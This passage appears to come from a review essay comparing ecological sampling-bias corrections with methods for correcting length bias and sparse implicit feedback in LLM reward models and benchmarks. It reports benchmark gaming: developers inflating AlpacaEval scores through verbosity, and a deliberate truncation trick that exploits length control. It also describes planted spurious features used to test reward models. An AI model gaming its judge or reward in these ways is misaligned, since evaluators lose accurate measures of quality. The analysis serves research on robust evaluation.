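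If the model's environmental part is flexible enough, the best fit gives $D$ a coefficient of one. Holding $D$ constant then leaves $f(x)/a(x)$, which target-group background also estimates. This is an inference from the thinned process. In practice the two methods can give different results, because the model must estimate the coefficient from limited data and may use the density in another form. In Wightman and colleagues' study of Canadian vertebrates, the two methods produced very different maps of the north.

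### Comparing answers at equal length

The closest counterpart in AI began as a repair to a leaderboard. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo, acting as the judge, compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Developers found that they could raise their scores by making their chatbots wordier. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, therefore asked what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's choices:

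$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\Delta\ell}{\text{sd}(\Delta\ell)}\Big) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big).$$

The $\theta$ terms measure the general quality of the chatbot $m$ and the baseline $b$. The middle term measures the effect of the difference in length, $\Delta\ell$, and the $\tanh$ function makes each further increase in length count for less. The last term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. To get the controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and averaged the predictions over the instructions. Warton and colleagues treat distance from a road the same way, although neither paper mentions the connection.

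A simplified version without the $\tanh$ shows how much the correction can matter. Suppose a chatbot has a quality advantage of 0.2, the judge adds 0.5 for every 100 extra tokens, and the chatbot's answers are 200 tokens longer than the baseline's. The raw win rate is $\sigma(0.2 + 1.0)$, or 77%. Setting the length term to zero lowers it to $\sigma(0.2)$, or 55%.

Length control made AlpacaEval much harder to game. GPT-4's raw win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% when prompted to be concise to 64.3% when prompted to give as much detail as possible. With length control, the win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Length control also raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's chatbot ranking and Chatbot Arena's, which is based on human judgments, from 0.94 to 0.98.

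The better match suggests that the automatic judge, or the developers who had tuned their models to score well with it, gave length more weight than people did. It doesn't show that people are wrong to prefer longer answers, because Arena's main ranking did not control for length and so included any preference its users had for longer answers.

A few months later, LMSYS, which ran Arena, applied the same idea to human choices. *Does style matter?* (2024) added four style features to the Bradley–Terry model that ranks chatbots: length, and the numbers of headers, lists and bold phrases. It entered each feature as the difference between the two answers' values divided by the sum of those values, so that 20 extra tokens matter more in a 20-token answer than in a 500-token one. The coefficient for length was 0.249, and none of the others exceeded 0.031. Holding style constant lowered GPT-4o mini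 from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

The coefficients also depend on which features the model includes. Without length in the model, the coefficient for lists was 0.111 instead of 0.031. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so when length is left out, the coefficient for lists includes part of the effect of length. A covariate's coefficient can include the effect of anything correlated with it that the model omits, including quality. LMSYS acknowledges that length may go together with substance, as when a chatbot explains its reasoning step by step. Arena repeats the warning for its later "sentiment control", since answers with a positive tone may also be better.

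### Correcting a reward model's scores

A leaderboard needs only an average for each chatbot, but a reward model has to score individual answers, and a policy is then trained to produce the answers that score highest. Work on length in reward models dates back at least to *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), which scored 4,000 outputs from a chatbot and found that the reward rose with length.

The simplest remedy is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward for every character. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, found that this often helps but is hard to tune, because reward models use different scales. A penalty of 0.001 per character worsened one reward model's ranking of chatbots and had no effect on another's. In *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025), training the reward model to depend less on length worked better than adding a penalty afterwards.

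Huang and colleagues estimate the bias from the reward model's own scores. They assume that each score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length:

$$r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(\ell(y)).$$

One method calculates the typical score at each length from a large set of scored answers, using local regression, which fits a separate line to the points around each length. It then subtracts the typical score for an answer's length from that answer's score. This doesn't require retraining the reward model or collecting new judgements, and processing 300,000 answers took 30 seconds on one processor.

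Across 33 reward models, the average absolute correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. A version that also included the fixed penalty raised accuracy on RewardBench by 3.1 points on average, and the few models that got worse lost at most about a point. Policies trained on the calibrated scores had higher length-controlled win rates, by about 9.5 points for a Llama model and 7 for a Gemma model. Calibration also reduced how much preference training lowered the models' results on eight other benchmarks, including tests of mathematics and general knowledge. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) applies a similar idea during training, using a small model to learn the curve relating length to reward.

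Other methods build the separation into the reward model. ODIN puts two output layers, or heads, on the same language model, one for a quality score and one for a length score. Training rewards the length head for correlating with the number of tokens and penalises the quality head for any such correlation. Developers then discard the length head and train the policy using only the quality score. A new policy can still produce answers very different from the ones used to estimate the bias, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one feature redirects the policy towards others.

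### Removing the feature from the representation

ODIN penalises the ordinary linear correlation, so a reward model could pass its test and still favor, say, answers of medium length. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, penalise mutual information instead, a measure that is zero only when two quantities are completely unrelated. Their method, DIR, works on the reward model's internal representation of each pair of answers, $H$. A small classifier $q$ tries to work out from $H$ whether the chosen answer is the longer one, a label written $b$. The reward model then trains on the usual preference loss plus a multiple of

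$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big[\log q(b_i \mid H_i) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\log q(b_j \mid H_i)\Big],$$

where $B$ is the number of pairs in a training batch. The first term is high when the classifier recognises the right label for each pair. The second is its average over labels taken from all the pairs in the batch. If the representation contains no information about length, the classifier does no better with the right label than with a random one, and the penalty is about zero.

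DIR reduced the effect of naturally occurring length on the reward model's scores less than this might suggest. The correlation between score and length on RM-Bench fell only from 0.533 to 0.468. Policies trained with DIR still averaged 66.2% on nine benchmarks, compared with 63.9% for those trained with the next best reward model, and gave somewhat shorter answers than the starting model (679 tokens instead of 754).

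The results were much clearer for a bias that Li and colleagues planted. They added a small number of pairs in which an answer in bold beat the same answer in plain text. An ordinary reward model then preferred bold text 89% of the time, and DIR brought this down to 51%. The correct rate is 50%, because the two texts have the same words, but nobody knows the right correlation for length, since some long answers are better. In the training data for the length experiment, the chosen answers were shorter on average than the rejected ones, so a simple imbalance can't explain why the ordinary reward model favored length.

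All of these methods need someone to name the feature. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. Their reward model, CausalRM (a different paper uses the same name), splits the internal representation of an answer into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part. Only the causal part can affect the score, and a penalty limits how much information that part holds. A second predictor is trained to predict people's preferences from the non-causal part. Training reverses the error signal from this predictor, so the language model learns to keep information that helps predict preferences out of the non-causal part. Another training term requires the two parts together to reconstruct the original representation, which stops the model from discarding information.

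To test CausalRM, they added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. On test data where the phrase appeared at random, an ordinary reward model was 11.4 points less accurate than if it had trained on clean data, compared with a drop of 1.7 points for CausalRM. On mathematics problems, CausalRM's average score hardly varied with the length of the solution, whereas the other reward models favored shorter solutions. That test used only preferred solutions, which makes it more informative than a correlation across good and bad answers. A policy trained on CausalRM got 74.0% of the problems right, compared with 67.8% for one trained on an ordinary reward model.

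CausalRM resists the planted phrase, but it isn't clear from the training objective why. The objective removes from the non-causal part anything that predicts preferences, and a phrase that appears in 80% of chosen answers predicts them very well. The phrase should therefore end up in the causal part, where it can affect the score. The limit on information may remove it, but the same limit applies to genuine signs of quality. Yang and colleagues have good evidence that the method works on the biases they tried, but the objective itself doesn't distinguish an incidental feature from a reason for the preference.

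### When the bias and the cause go together

Bias covariates are rarely independent of what modellers want to measure. In the region Warton and colleagues studied, the main roads ran along ridgetops and most people lived near the coast, so distance from a road was correlated with elevation and most of the climate variables. Similarly, longer answers tend to be more thorough.

A small linear model shows how much this matters. Let $x$ be a true cause and $z$ a source of bias. Both have a standard deviation of one, their correlation is $\rho$, and each has a true effect of one on the outcome. Ignoring $z$ gives an estimated effect of $1 + \rho$ for $x$. Including both in the same regression gives the right answer on average, but with a standard error $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times as large as if the two were uncorrelated. Removing everything associated with $z$ from the outcome before estimating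 the effect of $x$ gives $1 - \rho^2$.

| Correlation of cause and bias | Estimated effect if the bias is ignored | Standard error if both are fitted together | Estimated effect if the bias is removed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 times | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.2 times | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 1.80 | 1.7 times | 0.36 |
| 0.95 | 1.95 | 3.2 times | 0.10 |

Fitting both together, as Warton and colleagues do, is the best of the three if there is enough data. When roads follow ridges, their method loses precision, but that alone doesn't make it biased as long as both variables are measured well. If the model has only a rough measure of the true cause, it will attribute some of the cause's effect to the bias covariate.

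Post-hoc calibration, like the last column, subtracts the whole relationship between score and length, including any part that exists because longer answers are better. Huang and colleagues justify this by assuming that the average difference in true quality between any two lengths is zero. But if true quality rises by 0.3 for every 100 tokens and the reward model adds an undeserved 0.2, the calibration measures a slope of 0.5 and removes all of it, so the corrected scores underrate long answers by 0.3 per 100 tokens. ODIN's quality head has a similar problem, because the penalty pushes its correlation with length towards zero even if true quality correlates positively with length.

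Dubois and colleagues found that a developer could exploit the correlation. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. Nearly all the bad answers were now short, so the regression attributed their losses to length. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%. They then added a small penalty on the length weight, so that the regression attributes results to the chatbot's quality first and only the remainder to length. This lowered the length-controlled win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure.

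More data or a better regression can't help if the covariate affects the target. *Estimating animal utilization distributions from multiple data types* (2019), which combines several kinds of animal sightings, explicitly states the usual assumption that the variables explaining observers' effort have no direct effect on the animals. If roads affect the animals, holding distance to roads constant removes that effect along with the observers' bias. *Using Temporal Replication and Partial Pooling to Improve Practical Identifiability* (2026) likewise uses separate variables for abundance and observation.

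The two ecological corrections give different results for the pioneer plant that grows on disturbed ground. The plant is four times as common at roadside sites as elsewhere. If observers visit each roadside site nine times as often as each of the others, sightings per site are 36 times as frequent by the road. Correcting with a target group that has no preference for roadsides removes the factor of nine and keeps the plant's real factor of four. A model that treats distance from the road as a bias covariate, and has no separate measure of disturbance, removes the full factor of 36 and wrongly shows the plant as equally common everywhere. Both methods would give this wrong result if the target group shared the plant's fourfold preference.

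### Answers that need to be long

Length is a harder case than roads. A road is separate from the koala seen beside it, but length is a property of the answer itself, and a fuller explanation takes more words. Dubois and colleagues treat length as a mediator, meaning that the chatbot's behavior affects length, which in turn affects the judge's preference. They remove the part of the preference that comes through length. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2025) divides an automatic judge's preferences into a part that doesn't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency, and a part that reflects the amount of information in the answer. In its experiments, length affected the judge through the amount of information. Holding length constant may therefore remove some credit for being informative along with any credit for padding.

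It is also unclear what length to hold answers to. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that many questions have no well-defined expected length, and that it is better to test chatbots on instructions that specify one. It also shows that length control can still be gamed somewhat, since changing the length requested from a single chatbot moved its length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%.

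Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that the right weight on length depends on the prompt. Someone who asks for an explanation suited to a five-year-old may want a long answer, they suggest, while someone who asks what makes garlic spicy wants a short one. Their method, ALBM, keeps ODIN's two heads and adds a third that reads the prompt and decides how much the length score should count:

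$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{quality}}(x,y) + p(x)\, r_{\text{length}}(x,y).$$

They trained several reward models on WebGPT, the dataset in which Singhal and colleagues found the strongest link between length and score. The table gives each model's accuracy, and how often it disagreed with the raters when they chose the longer answer and when they chose the shorter one.

| Reward model | Accuracy (%) | Wrong when raters chose the longer answer (%) | Wrong when raters chose the shorter answer (%) |
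|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2 | 19.5 | 64.2 |
| Trained on length-balanced data | 59.1 | 44.3 | 37.2 |
| ODIN | 57.9 | 45.1 | 39.1 |
| ALBM | 63.2 | 30.5 | 46.6 |

Bu and colleagues call the pairs in which raters chose the longer answer "length-sensitive" and conclude that ODIN fails where length legitimately matters. But they sorted the pairs only by which answer won, without checking whether the prompt called for a long answer, so the length-sensitive group would also include any pairs in which padding swayed the rater. Any reward model that stops favoring length will disagree with the raters more often in that group and less often in the other, whether or not the raters had good reasons for their choices. ODIN's lower overall accuracy is also ambiguous, because a reward model that corrects the raters' bias should disagree with them more often.

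The policies provide somewhat better evidence. With GPT-4o as the judge, the policy trained on ALBM beat the one trained on the ordinary reward model in 37% of comparisons and lost 28%, with the rest tied. ODIN's policy won 28% and lost 31%. Answers averaged 228 tokens for ALBM's policy, 261 for the ordinary policy and 206 for ODIN's, so extra length can't explain ALBM's advantage over the ordinary policy, though it might explain its advantage over ODIN if GPT-4o favors longer answers.

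ALBM was more accurate than ODIN with every base model and dataset that Bu and colleagues tried, but it was sometimes less accurate than the ordinary reward model. With Llama 3 as the base, ALBM's accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 64.5% for the ordinary model.

Letting the weight vary with the prompt removes the crude assumption that length matters equally for every question. But ALBM learns the weight from the same raters' choices, so it can learn to reward longer legal answers whether people want detail when they ask for legal advice or merely find long answers impressive.

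## Estimating who gives feedback: detection models and propensity weighting

When a user gives no feedback, developers can't tell whether she disliked the answer or just didn't bother to react. Some researchers therefore estimate the propensity, the probability that a response receives feedback, and use it to correct the reward model. Ecologists have the same problem with animals that are present but go unnoticed. If they visit each place only once, they generally can't separate how common a species is from how easily observers detect it. Likewise, developers with only one signal per response generally can't separate how much users like a response from how likely they are to give feedback on it.

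Explicit feedback is very rare in everyday use. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 developers at Google who used an AI coding assistant over nine weeks. Every response had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but the developers used them on only about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. The sample included only developers who had made more than ten requests, which excluded people briefly trying the tool. If the 200 ratings were used to represent all the turns, each would stand for about 180. Records of users copying or sharing responses are easier to collect, but they capture only successes.

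### Satisfaction and action in ImplicitRM

Wang and colleagues designed a method called ImplicitRM to train reward models on such signals. It is based on their formula $Y = Y^* \times T$, in which a copy requires both satisfaction and action. Detection models in ecology have the same structure, because an observer records a species only if it is present and she detects it. (The parallel is an inference from the two models. Wang and colleagues draw on research into recommender systems, not ecology.)

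Let $p$ be the probability that a user likes a given response and let $t$ be the propensity. A copied response must have been liked, but an uncopied one could belong to any of three groups. If liking and acting are independent for a given response, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each group.

| Group | User likes it | User is disposed to act | Copy | Probability if there is no copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
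| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | No | $(1-p)\,t/(1-pt)$ |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | No | $p\,(1-t)/(1-pt)$ |
| Negative and passive | No | No | No | $(1-p)(1-t)/(1-pt)$ |

For example, suppose that users like 60% of a certain kind of response and copy 20% of the ones they like. There is then a 55% chance that a user liked a response of this kind that they didn't copy. A reward model that treated every uncopied response as a failure would be wrong about more than half of them.

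ImplicitRM has to learn $p$ and $t$ together. A language model, which stays fixed, converts each prompt and response into a list of numbers, and two small neural networks read the list. One predicts $p$ and later serves as the reward model, while the other predicts $t$. Training repeats three steps:

1. The networks predict $p$ and $t$ for a batch of responses.
2. The formulas in the table turn these predictions into group probabilities. Copied responses go into the positive and active group with certainty.
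3. With the group probabilities held fixed, the first network adjusts $p$ towards the total probability of the two positive groups, and the second adjusts $t$ towards the total probability of the two active groups.

Wang and colleagues prove that this objective is unbiased. On average, it equals the loss that a developer would calculate if she knew whether every user liked every response. The proof rests on the fact that the probability of liking, averaged over copied and uncopied cases, is the overall probability of liking:

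$$\mathbb{E}_{Y}\big[P(Y^*=1 \mid Y, x)\big] = P(Y^*=1 \mid x).$$

The theorem requires the group probabilities to be correct already. Calculating them for an uncopied response requires the true $p$ and $t$, but $p$ is what the reward model is supposed to learn. So the theorem shows that the objective is right when the estimates are right, but not that training will find the right estimates.

### Why one copy rate has many explanations

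Suppose users copy 40% of factual answers and 4% of chat replies. They may like both equally but rarely copy chat replies, or they may copy whatever they like but dislike most chat replies. The table shows three combinations that produce exactly these copy rates.

| Explanation | Factual: liked | Factual: propensity | Chat: liked | Chat: propensity | Chance that an uncopied chat reply was liked |
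|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habits differ | 80% | 50% | 80% | 5% | 79% |
| Satisfaction differs | 80% | 50% | 8% | 50% | 4% |
| Both differ equally | 63% | 63% | 20% | 20% | 17% |

ImplicitRM's training steps can't choose between them. If $c$ is the true copy rate for some kind of response, the average value towards which the first network adjusts $p$ is

$$c + (1-c)\,\frac{p\,(1-t)}{1-pt}.$$

Whenever $pt = c$, this simplifies to $p$, so the network is already at its target and stops changing. The same is true of $t$. Training can therefore stop at any row of the table, even with a larger log of copies.

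The equations also treat the two networks identically. Both have the same design and read the same input, so a developer could swap them and the fit to the data would be exactly as good. If they began with identical predictions and could adjust them freely for each kind of response, they would receive identical updates and end at the square root of the copy rate, as in the last row. In practice they start from different random weights, but those weights contain no information about which network should represent satisfaction. (This analysis follows from the published formulas. Wang and colleagues do not discuss it.)

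Sightings alone likewise cannot separate a species' density from observers' effort, and some ecological models must also separate a third factor. *Estimation of species relative abundances and habitat preferences using opportunistic data* (2017), a study of 34 bird species, models counts as a product of abundance, observers' effort and the species' detectability. It has to redefine its parameters before estimating them.

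### Information from the shape of a curve

A model can sometimes separate satisfaction from propensity by assuming that each follows a particular curve. Suppose that users copy answers more often as the answers improve, and that the copy rate levels off at 40%. If propensity is constant and satisfaction follows a logistic curve that rises to 100%, the propensity must be 40%. But if some users dislike even the best answers, so that satisfaction levels off at 80%, the propensity must be 50%. Both explanations fit the data equally well, and the model arrives at 40% only because it assumes that satisfaction rises to 100%.

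Hastie and Fithian (2013) made this objection to a method meant to estimate how common a species is from presence-only data. The method got its answer by assuming a logistic curve, and ecologists rarely have grounds to believe that the curve is exactly right. Stoudt, de Valpine and Fithian later drew a general distinction between quantities that the data determine whatever the shape of the curves and quantities that the data determine only if the modeller has chosen the right shape. ImplicitRM's estimates are at best in the second group. Its networks are flexible, so it isn't clear what shape they assume.

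Rare feedback makes the shape of the logistic curve less informative about how high the propensity is, because the flattening that could reveal this appears only as probabilities become high. While probabilities are low, the curve rises almost exponentially. Fithian and colleagues point out that a logistic model of detection is therefore nearly the same as an exponential one when detection is rare.

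In the worst case, a reward model and its exact opposite fit the data equally well. If satisfaction is $\sigma(u)$ and the propensity is $e^{v}$, then

$$\sigma(u)\,e^{v} = \sigma(-u)\,e^{u+v}.$$

For instance, users might like 75% of good answers and 25% of poor ones, and copy 1% of whatever they like. Or they might like 25% of good answers and 75% of poor ones, and copy 3% of the good answers they like and 0.33% of the poor ones they like. Under both accounts, users copy 0.75% of good answers and 0.25% of poor ones, and both accounts use the same two types of curve.

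### Tests with simulated users

Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three public datasets in which people or AI judges had rated responses. They converted the ratings to "liked" or "disliked", simulated which users would act instead of using data on real copying, and hid the original ratings from the reward model. The table gives $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions of the hidden ratings and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average rating.

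| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat uncopied responses as disliked | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| Best rival on that dataset | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

ImplicitRM's advantage was largest when feedback was scarce. On UltraFeedback, it led the method that treats uncopied responses as disliked by about 0.65 when the simulation recorded a tenth of the liked responses, and by 0.10 when the simulation recorded nine tenths. On a test of refusing harmful requests, a policy based on Qwen2.5, an open language model, scored 0.926 when trained with ImplicitRM and 0.838 when trained with a reward model that treated uncopied responses as disliked.

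These are good results, but the simulation leaves out the difference between factual answers and chat replies. Simulated users acted with a probability that depended only on whether they liked the response. Wang and colleagues then randomly adjusted the data until the chosen share of liked responses had been copied. In this model a disliked response is never copied, whatever its propensity, so only the propensities of liked responses affect the data. As the procedure is described, those were all the same.

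When propensities are equal, even a method that splits the copy rate evenly would improve on the simplest method, which treats uncopied responses as disliked. If users copy half the responses they like, the simplest method would give a certain success a score of 0.50. An even split would give it 0.71, which is closer to the true value of 1, and both would give a certain failure zero. ImplicitRM may do better than an even split, but the experiments don't show that it can recover propensities that vary.

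Wang and colleagues conclude that propensities differ between responses, because $R^2$ on HelpSteer fell from 0.311 to 0.219 when they stopped the second network from learning. However, the fall could also mean that the frozen network's propensities were wrong on average.

### Weighting by inverse propensity

Inverse propensity weighting corrects for uneven feedback by counting each recorded response in proportion to how unlikely it was to be recorded. Wang, Pan and colleagues, in *CausalRM* (2026), use it to train reward models on clicks, copies and upvotes. (This is a different method from Yang and colleagues' CausalRM.)

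In the standard form of the method, $o_i$ is 1 if response $i$ received feedback and 0 otherwise, $e(x_i)$ is its propensity, and $\ell$ is the loss from comparing the reward model's prediction with the feedback $y_i$. The training objective for $N$ responses is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{o_i}{e(x_i)}\,\ell\big(r(x_i), y_i\big).$$

On average $o_i$ equals $e(x_i)$, so the two cancel and every response counts once. Suppose a service shows 1,000 factual answers and 1,000 chat replies, and users rate 10% of the factual answers and 1% of the chat replies. The 100 ratings of factual answers each get a weight of 10, and the 10 ratings of chat replies each get a weight of 100. Both kinds then carry the same total weight, but one careless rating of a chat reply counts as much as ten ratings of factual answers.

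This works best when feedback records failures as well as successes. The service then knows which responses were rated, so it can estimate the propensity directly by training a model to predict whether a user will press either button. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016), a paper on search engines, notes that explicit feedback makes propensities much easier to estimate for this reason. When the feedback is copying, a user who was ready to copy a good response may leave one uncopied because they disliked it, so the service can't observe who was disposed to act. Weighting may add little when feedback records both outcomes, however, because under Zadrozny's two conditions a flexible enough model has no lasting bias to correct.

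Weighting does not solve the problem when a user's opinion affects whether she gives feedback. CausalRM is partly a response to this problem, and notes that people tend to rate responses they feel strongly about. Suppose that half of users like an answer, and that 1% of them rate it, compared with 2% of the other half. Only a third of its ratings will be positive. All these ratings are for the same answer, so they are assigned the same propensity and weight, and the proportion remains a third. Weighting helps only to the extent that the features of the response predict how strongly people will feel about it.

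Developers of recommender systems often have only clicks or purchases, so they have to assume a propensity. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) describes a common formula in which an item's propensity is the same for every user and rises with the number of interactions the item has received. The formula can produce probabilities above one, which the paper prevents by using a logistic curve. Both versions attribute popularity to exposure, though some items are popular because people like them. A chatbot developer who used the same formula for types of conversation would assume that habit alone explains why users copy factual answers more often.

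CausalRM reports gains of 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, two tests of how safely a trained policy responds to harmful requests. The method also corrects for errors in the feedback, so these figures don't show how much of the gain came from weighting.

### Feedback that is wrong as well as missing

A user may click "like" by accident or misjudge an answer. In *Debiased Recommendation with Noisy Feedback*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2024) addressed missing and mistaken feedback together for recommender systems. Several of them later worked on CausalRM, which models how mistakes arise and adjusts the loss to compensate.

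It is hard to know how common such mistakes are. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a program to detect suspicious labels, which flagged 1.4% of labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 39.0% in HH-RLHF and 47.8% in SHP. The last two datasets consist of comparisons, so some of the apparent noise may come from treating "better than the other one" as "good".

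Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, give an explicit formula for a loss of this kind. Let $\mu$ be the probability that a liked response is recorded as disliked, and $\nu$ the probability of the opposite error. Write $\ell_1$ and $\ell_0$ for the ordinary losses when the label is "liked" and "disliked". The corrected losses are

$$\tilde\ell_1 = \frac{(1-\nu)\,\ell_1 - \mu\,\ell_0}{1-\mu-\nu}, \qquad \tilde\ell_0 = \frac{(1-\mu)\,\ell_0 - \nu\,\ell_1}{1-\mu-\nu}.$$

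If $\mu$ and $\nu$ are correct and add up to less than one, the corrected loss equals, on average, the loss on error-free labels.

A missing copy is a special case of such an error, because it makes a liked response look disliked. Here $\mu = 1-t$ and $\nu = 0$, and the formulas reduce to

$$\tilde\ell_1 = \frac{\ell_1 - (1-t)\,\ell_0}{t}, \qquad \tilde\ell_0 = \ell_0.$$

If users copy half of the responses they like, each copied response contributes $2\ell_1 - \ell_0$ to the loss and each uncopied response contributes $\ell_0$. For responses that users like, these average to $\ell_1$, the correct loss. So a developer who knew the propensities could correct copy data with this formula, without ImplicitRM's group probabilities.

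But Pan and colleagues state that error rates that vary between responses generally cannot be identified from noisy feedback alone. Several of them also worked on ImplicitRM, which tries to estimate propensities in this situation. CleanRM avoids the problem with a small set of accurate labels. A network estimates error rates for each response, and the method uses them to reconstruct the true labels. Training adjusts the rates until the reconstructed labels resemble the accurate labels on similar responses.

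With accurate labels for 5% of the training data and simulated errors in the rest, CleanRM's $R^2$ on HelpSteer was 0.343, compared with −0.187 for ordinary training and 0.291 for the best competing method. A version that assumed the same error rate for every response reached only 0.100. Much of CleanRM's performance here comes from the accurate labels, and a log of copies contains no data of that kind.

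### Repeat visits

Ecologists usually separate presence from detection by visiting each site more than once. MacKenzie and colleagues (2002) developed the standard model. A species occupies a site with probability $\psi$, and each visit to an occupied site detects it with probability $d$. With two visits,

$$P(\text{detected on the first}) = \psi d, \qquad P(\text{detected on both}) = \psi d^2.$$

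Dividing the second by the first gives $d$, and dividing the first by $d$ gives $\psi$. If observers who find a species at a site usually find it there again, they are good at detecting it, and most sites without a record are probably empty. If they seldom find it again, they have probably missed it at many other sites.

MacKenzie and colleagues applied the model to records of calling frogs and toads at 32 wetlands in Maryland. They estimated that American toads occupied 49% of the sites, which was 44% more sites than observers had recorded them at. For spring peepers, the estimate was 85%, barely above the 83% of sites where observers had heard them.

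The same arithmetic would answer the question about chat replies. Suppose a service has two independent chances to observe whether users liked each of 10,000 replies, and each chance produces a positive signal for 4% of them. About 20 replies will have both signals if users like 80% of the replies and act on 5% of those they like, compared with about 200 if they like 8% and act on half of those.

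The calculation assumes that the species doesn't arrive or leave between visits, that observers never record it by mistake, and that one detection at an occupied site doesn't make another more or less likely. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) discusses a related method that estimates how many individuals are missing from several overlapping lists. The lists can't show how the missing individuals differ from the listed ones, so the estimate depends on an assumption, and more data of the same kind won't remove the uncertainty.

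A variable that affects only detection can also help. Wind, for example, makes a bird harder to hear but, over a single morning, doesn't change whether the bird lives there. If the variable accounts for all the differences in detection between places, any remaining differences in the records come from the species itself. Otherwise the modeller can estimate only relative changes in detection, unless the variable sometimes makes detection nearly certain or the modeller assumes a particular curve relating detection to the variable.

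In search engines, a result's position on the page is a variable of this kind. Moving a result changes its chance of being seen without changing its relevance. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* models a click as depending on whether the result is relevant and whether the user examined it, which is less likely further down the page. The paper acknowledges that position may also affect how relevant users think a result is, because they trust results near the top.

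A chat service could make the copy button more prominent for a random half of its replies. Suppose this raised the copy rate for chat replies from 4% to 20%. If users copy only replies they like, they must like at least 20% of chat replies, which rules out the explanation that they like only 8%. The original log could not provide this lower bound. The experiment would not show whether the true figure was 20% or 80%, and the bound could be wrong if the more prominent button led people to copy replies they didn't like.

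### What would count as a repeat visit for a user

A second signal from the same user about the same reply, such as a thumbs-up as well as a copy, could serve as the second visit. But some people use such buttons often and others never do. Suppose that users like 80% of replies, half of them never give a signal, and the other half give each signal independently on 10% of the replies they like. Each signal then appears on 4% of replies, and both appear on 0.4%. The two-visit formula gives a detection probability of 10% and an estimate that users like only 40% of replies, because it counts the replies liked by people who never give signals as not liked. Estimating propensities separately for each user would reduce this error, but not for those who never give any signal.

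Showing the same reply to two different users avoids the problem of shared habits, but the second user has her own taste, so her reaction isn't a second observation of the first user's opinion. If 4% of users copy a reply, and one user's opinions and habits are unrelated to the other's, both will copy it 0.16% of the time. This is true regardless of how many users like the reply and how often those who like it copy it. The two-visit formula would give estimates of 100% for the share of users who like the reply and 4% for the share who copy it. Using two different users makes sense only for qualities on which users agree, such as whether a piece of code runs.

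The user's next message may be more useful, because people reveal their opinions in it without being asked. In the Google study, Nam and colleagues used a language model to detect sentiment in developers' follow-up messages. About 8% of turns contained a positive or negative reaction, more than 13 times the share with a thumbs rating. Negative reactions appeared on about 7% of turns and positive ones on 1%, so a detection model would need separate propensities for annoyed and pleased users. It would also have to allow for labelling errors, since the automatic labels matched human judgements only 75% of the time.

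A follow-up message may also concern something other than the chatbot's first reply. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) collects messages in which users rephrased a request, corrected the chatbot or asked for clarification. It gives the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. That user may have liked the recipe as an answer to the original question. In ecological terms, the site has changed between visits. A language model classified only 47.9% of the collected feedback as applying to everyone who asked the same question.

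An AI judge could also assess every reply, but it may miss the problem the user noticed. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had models revise flawed answers with and without the user's feedback, then looked at cases from real conversations where only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem. The judge preferred that revision in 34% of these cases when a large model wrote both versions, and in 54% when a small model did.

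That leaves the rare turns on which a person gives two kinds of feedback on the same reply. Nam and colleagues found 32 turns with both a thumbs rating and a clearly positive or negative follow-up. The two signals tended to agree, but 32 turns are far too few to estimate how propensities vary across kinds of request.

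## Collecting or combining different data

Developers rarely get two kinds of feedback on the same reply by chance, so those who want both usually have to plan to collect them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar think that reward modelling relies too heavily on data that services gather in passing. They argue that better model architectures can help only to a limited extent, and that developers should plan which prompts, responses and people to bring together. Fithian and colleagues argue similarly in ecology that when a cause and a source of bias nearly coincide, a small amount of unbiased data may be the only solid evidence for telling them apart.

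### Thinning the records

Ecologists who can't run a new survey often try to make their old records more like survey data by thinning them, which means deleting some of the sightings from places that have many. *The great urban shift*, a forecast of how climate change will alter the species living in cities, removes records that lie close together so that the rest approximate a systematic sample.

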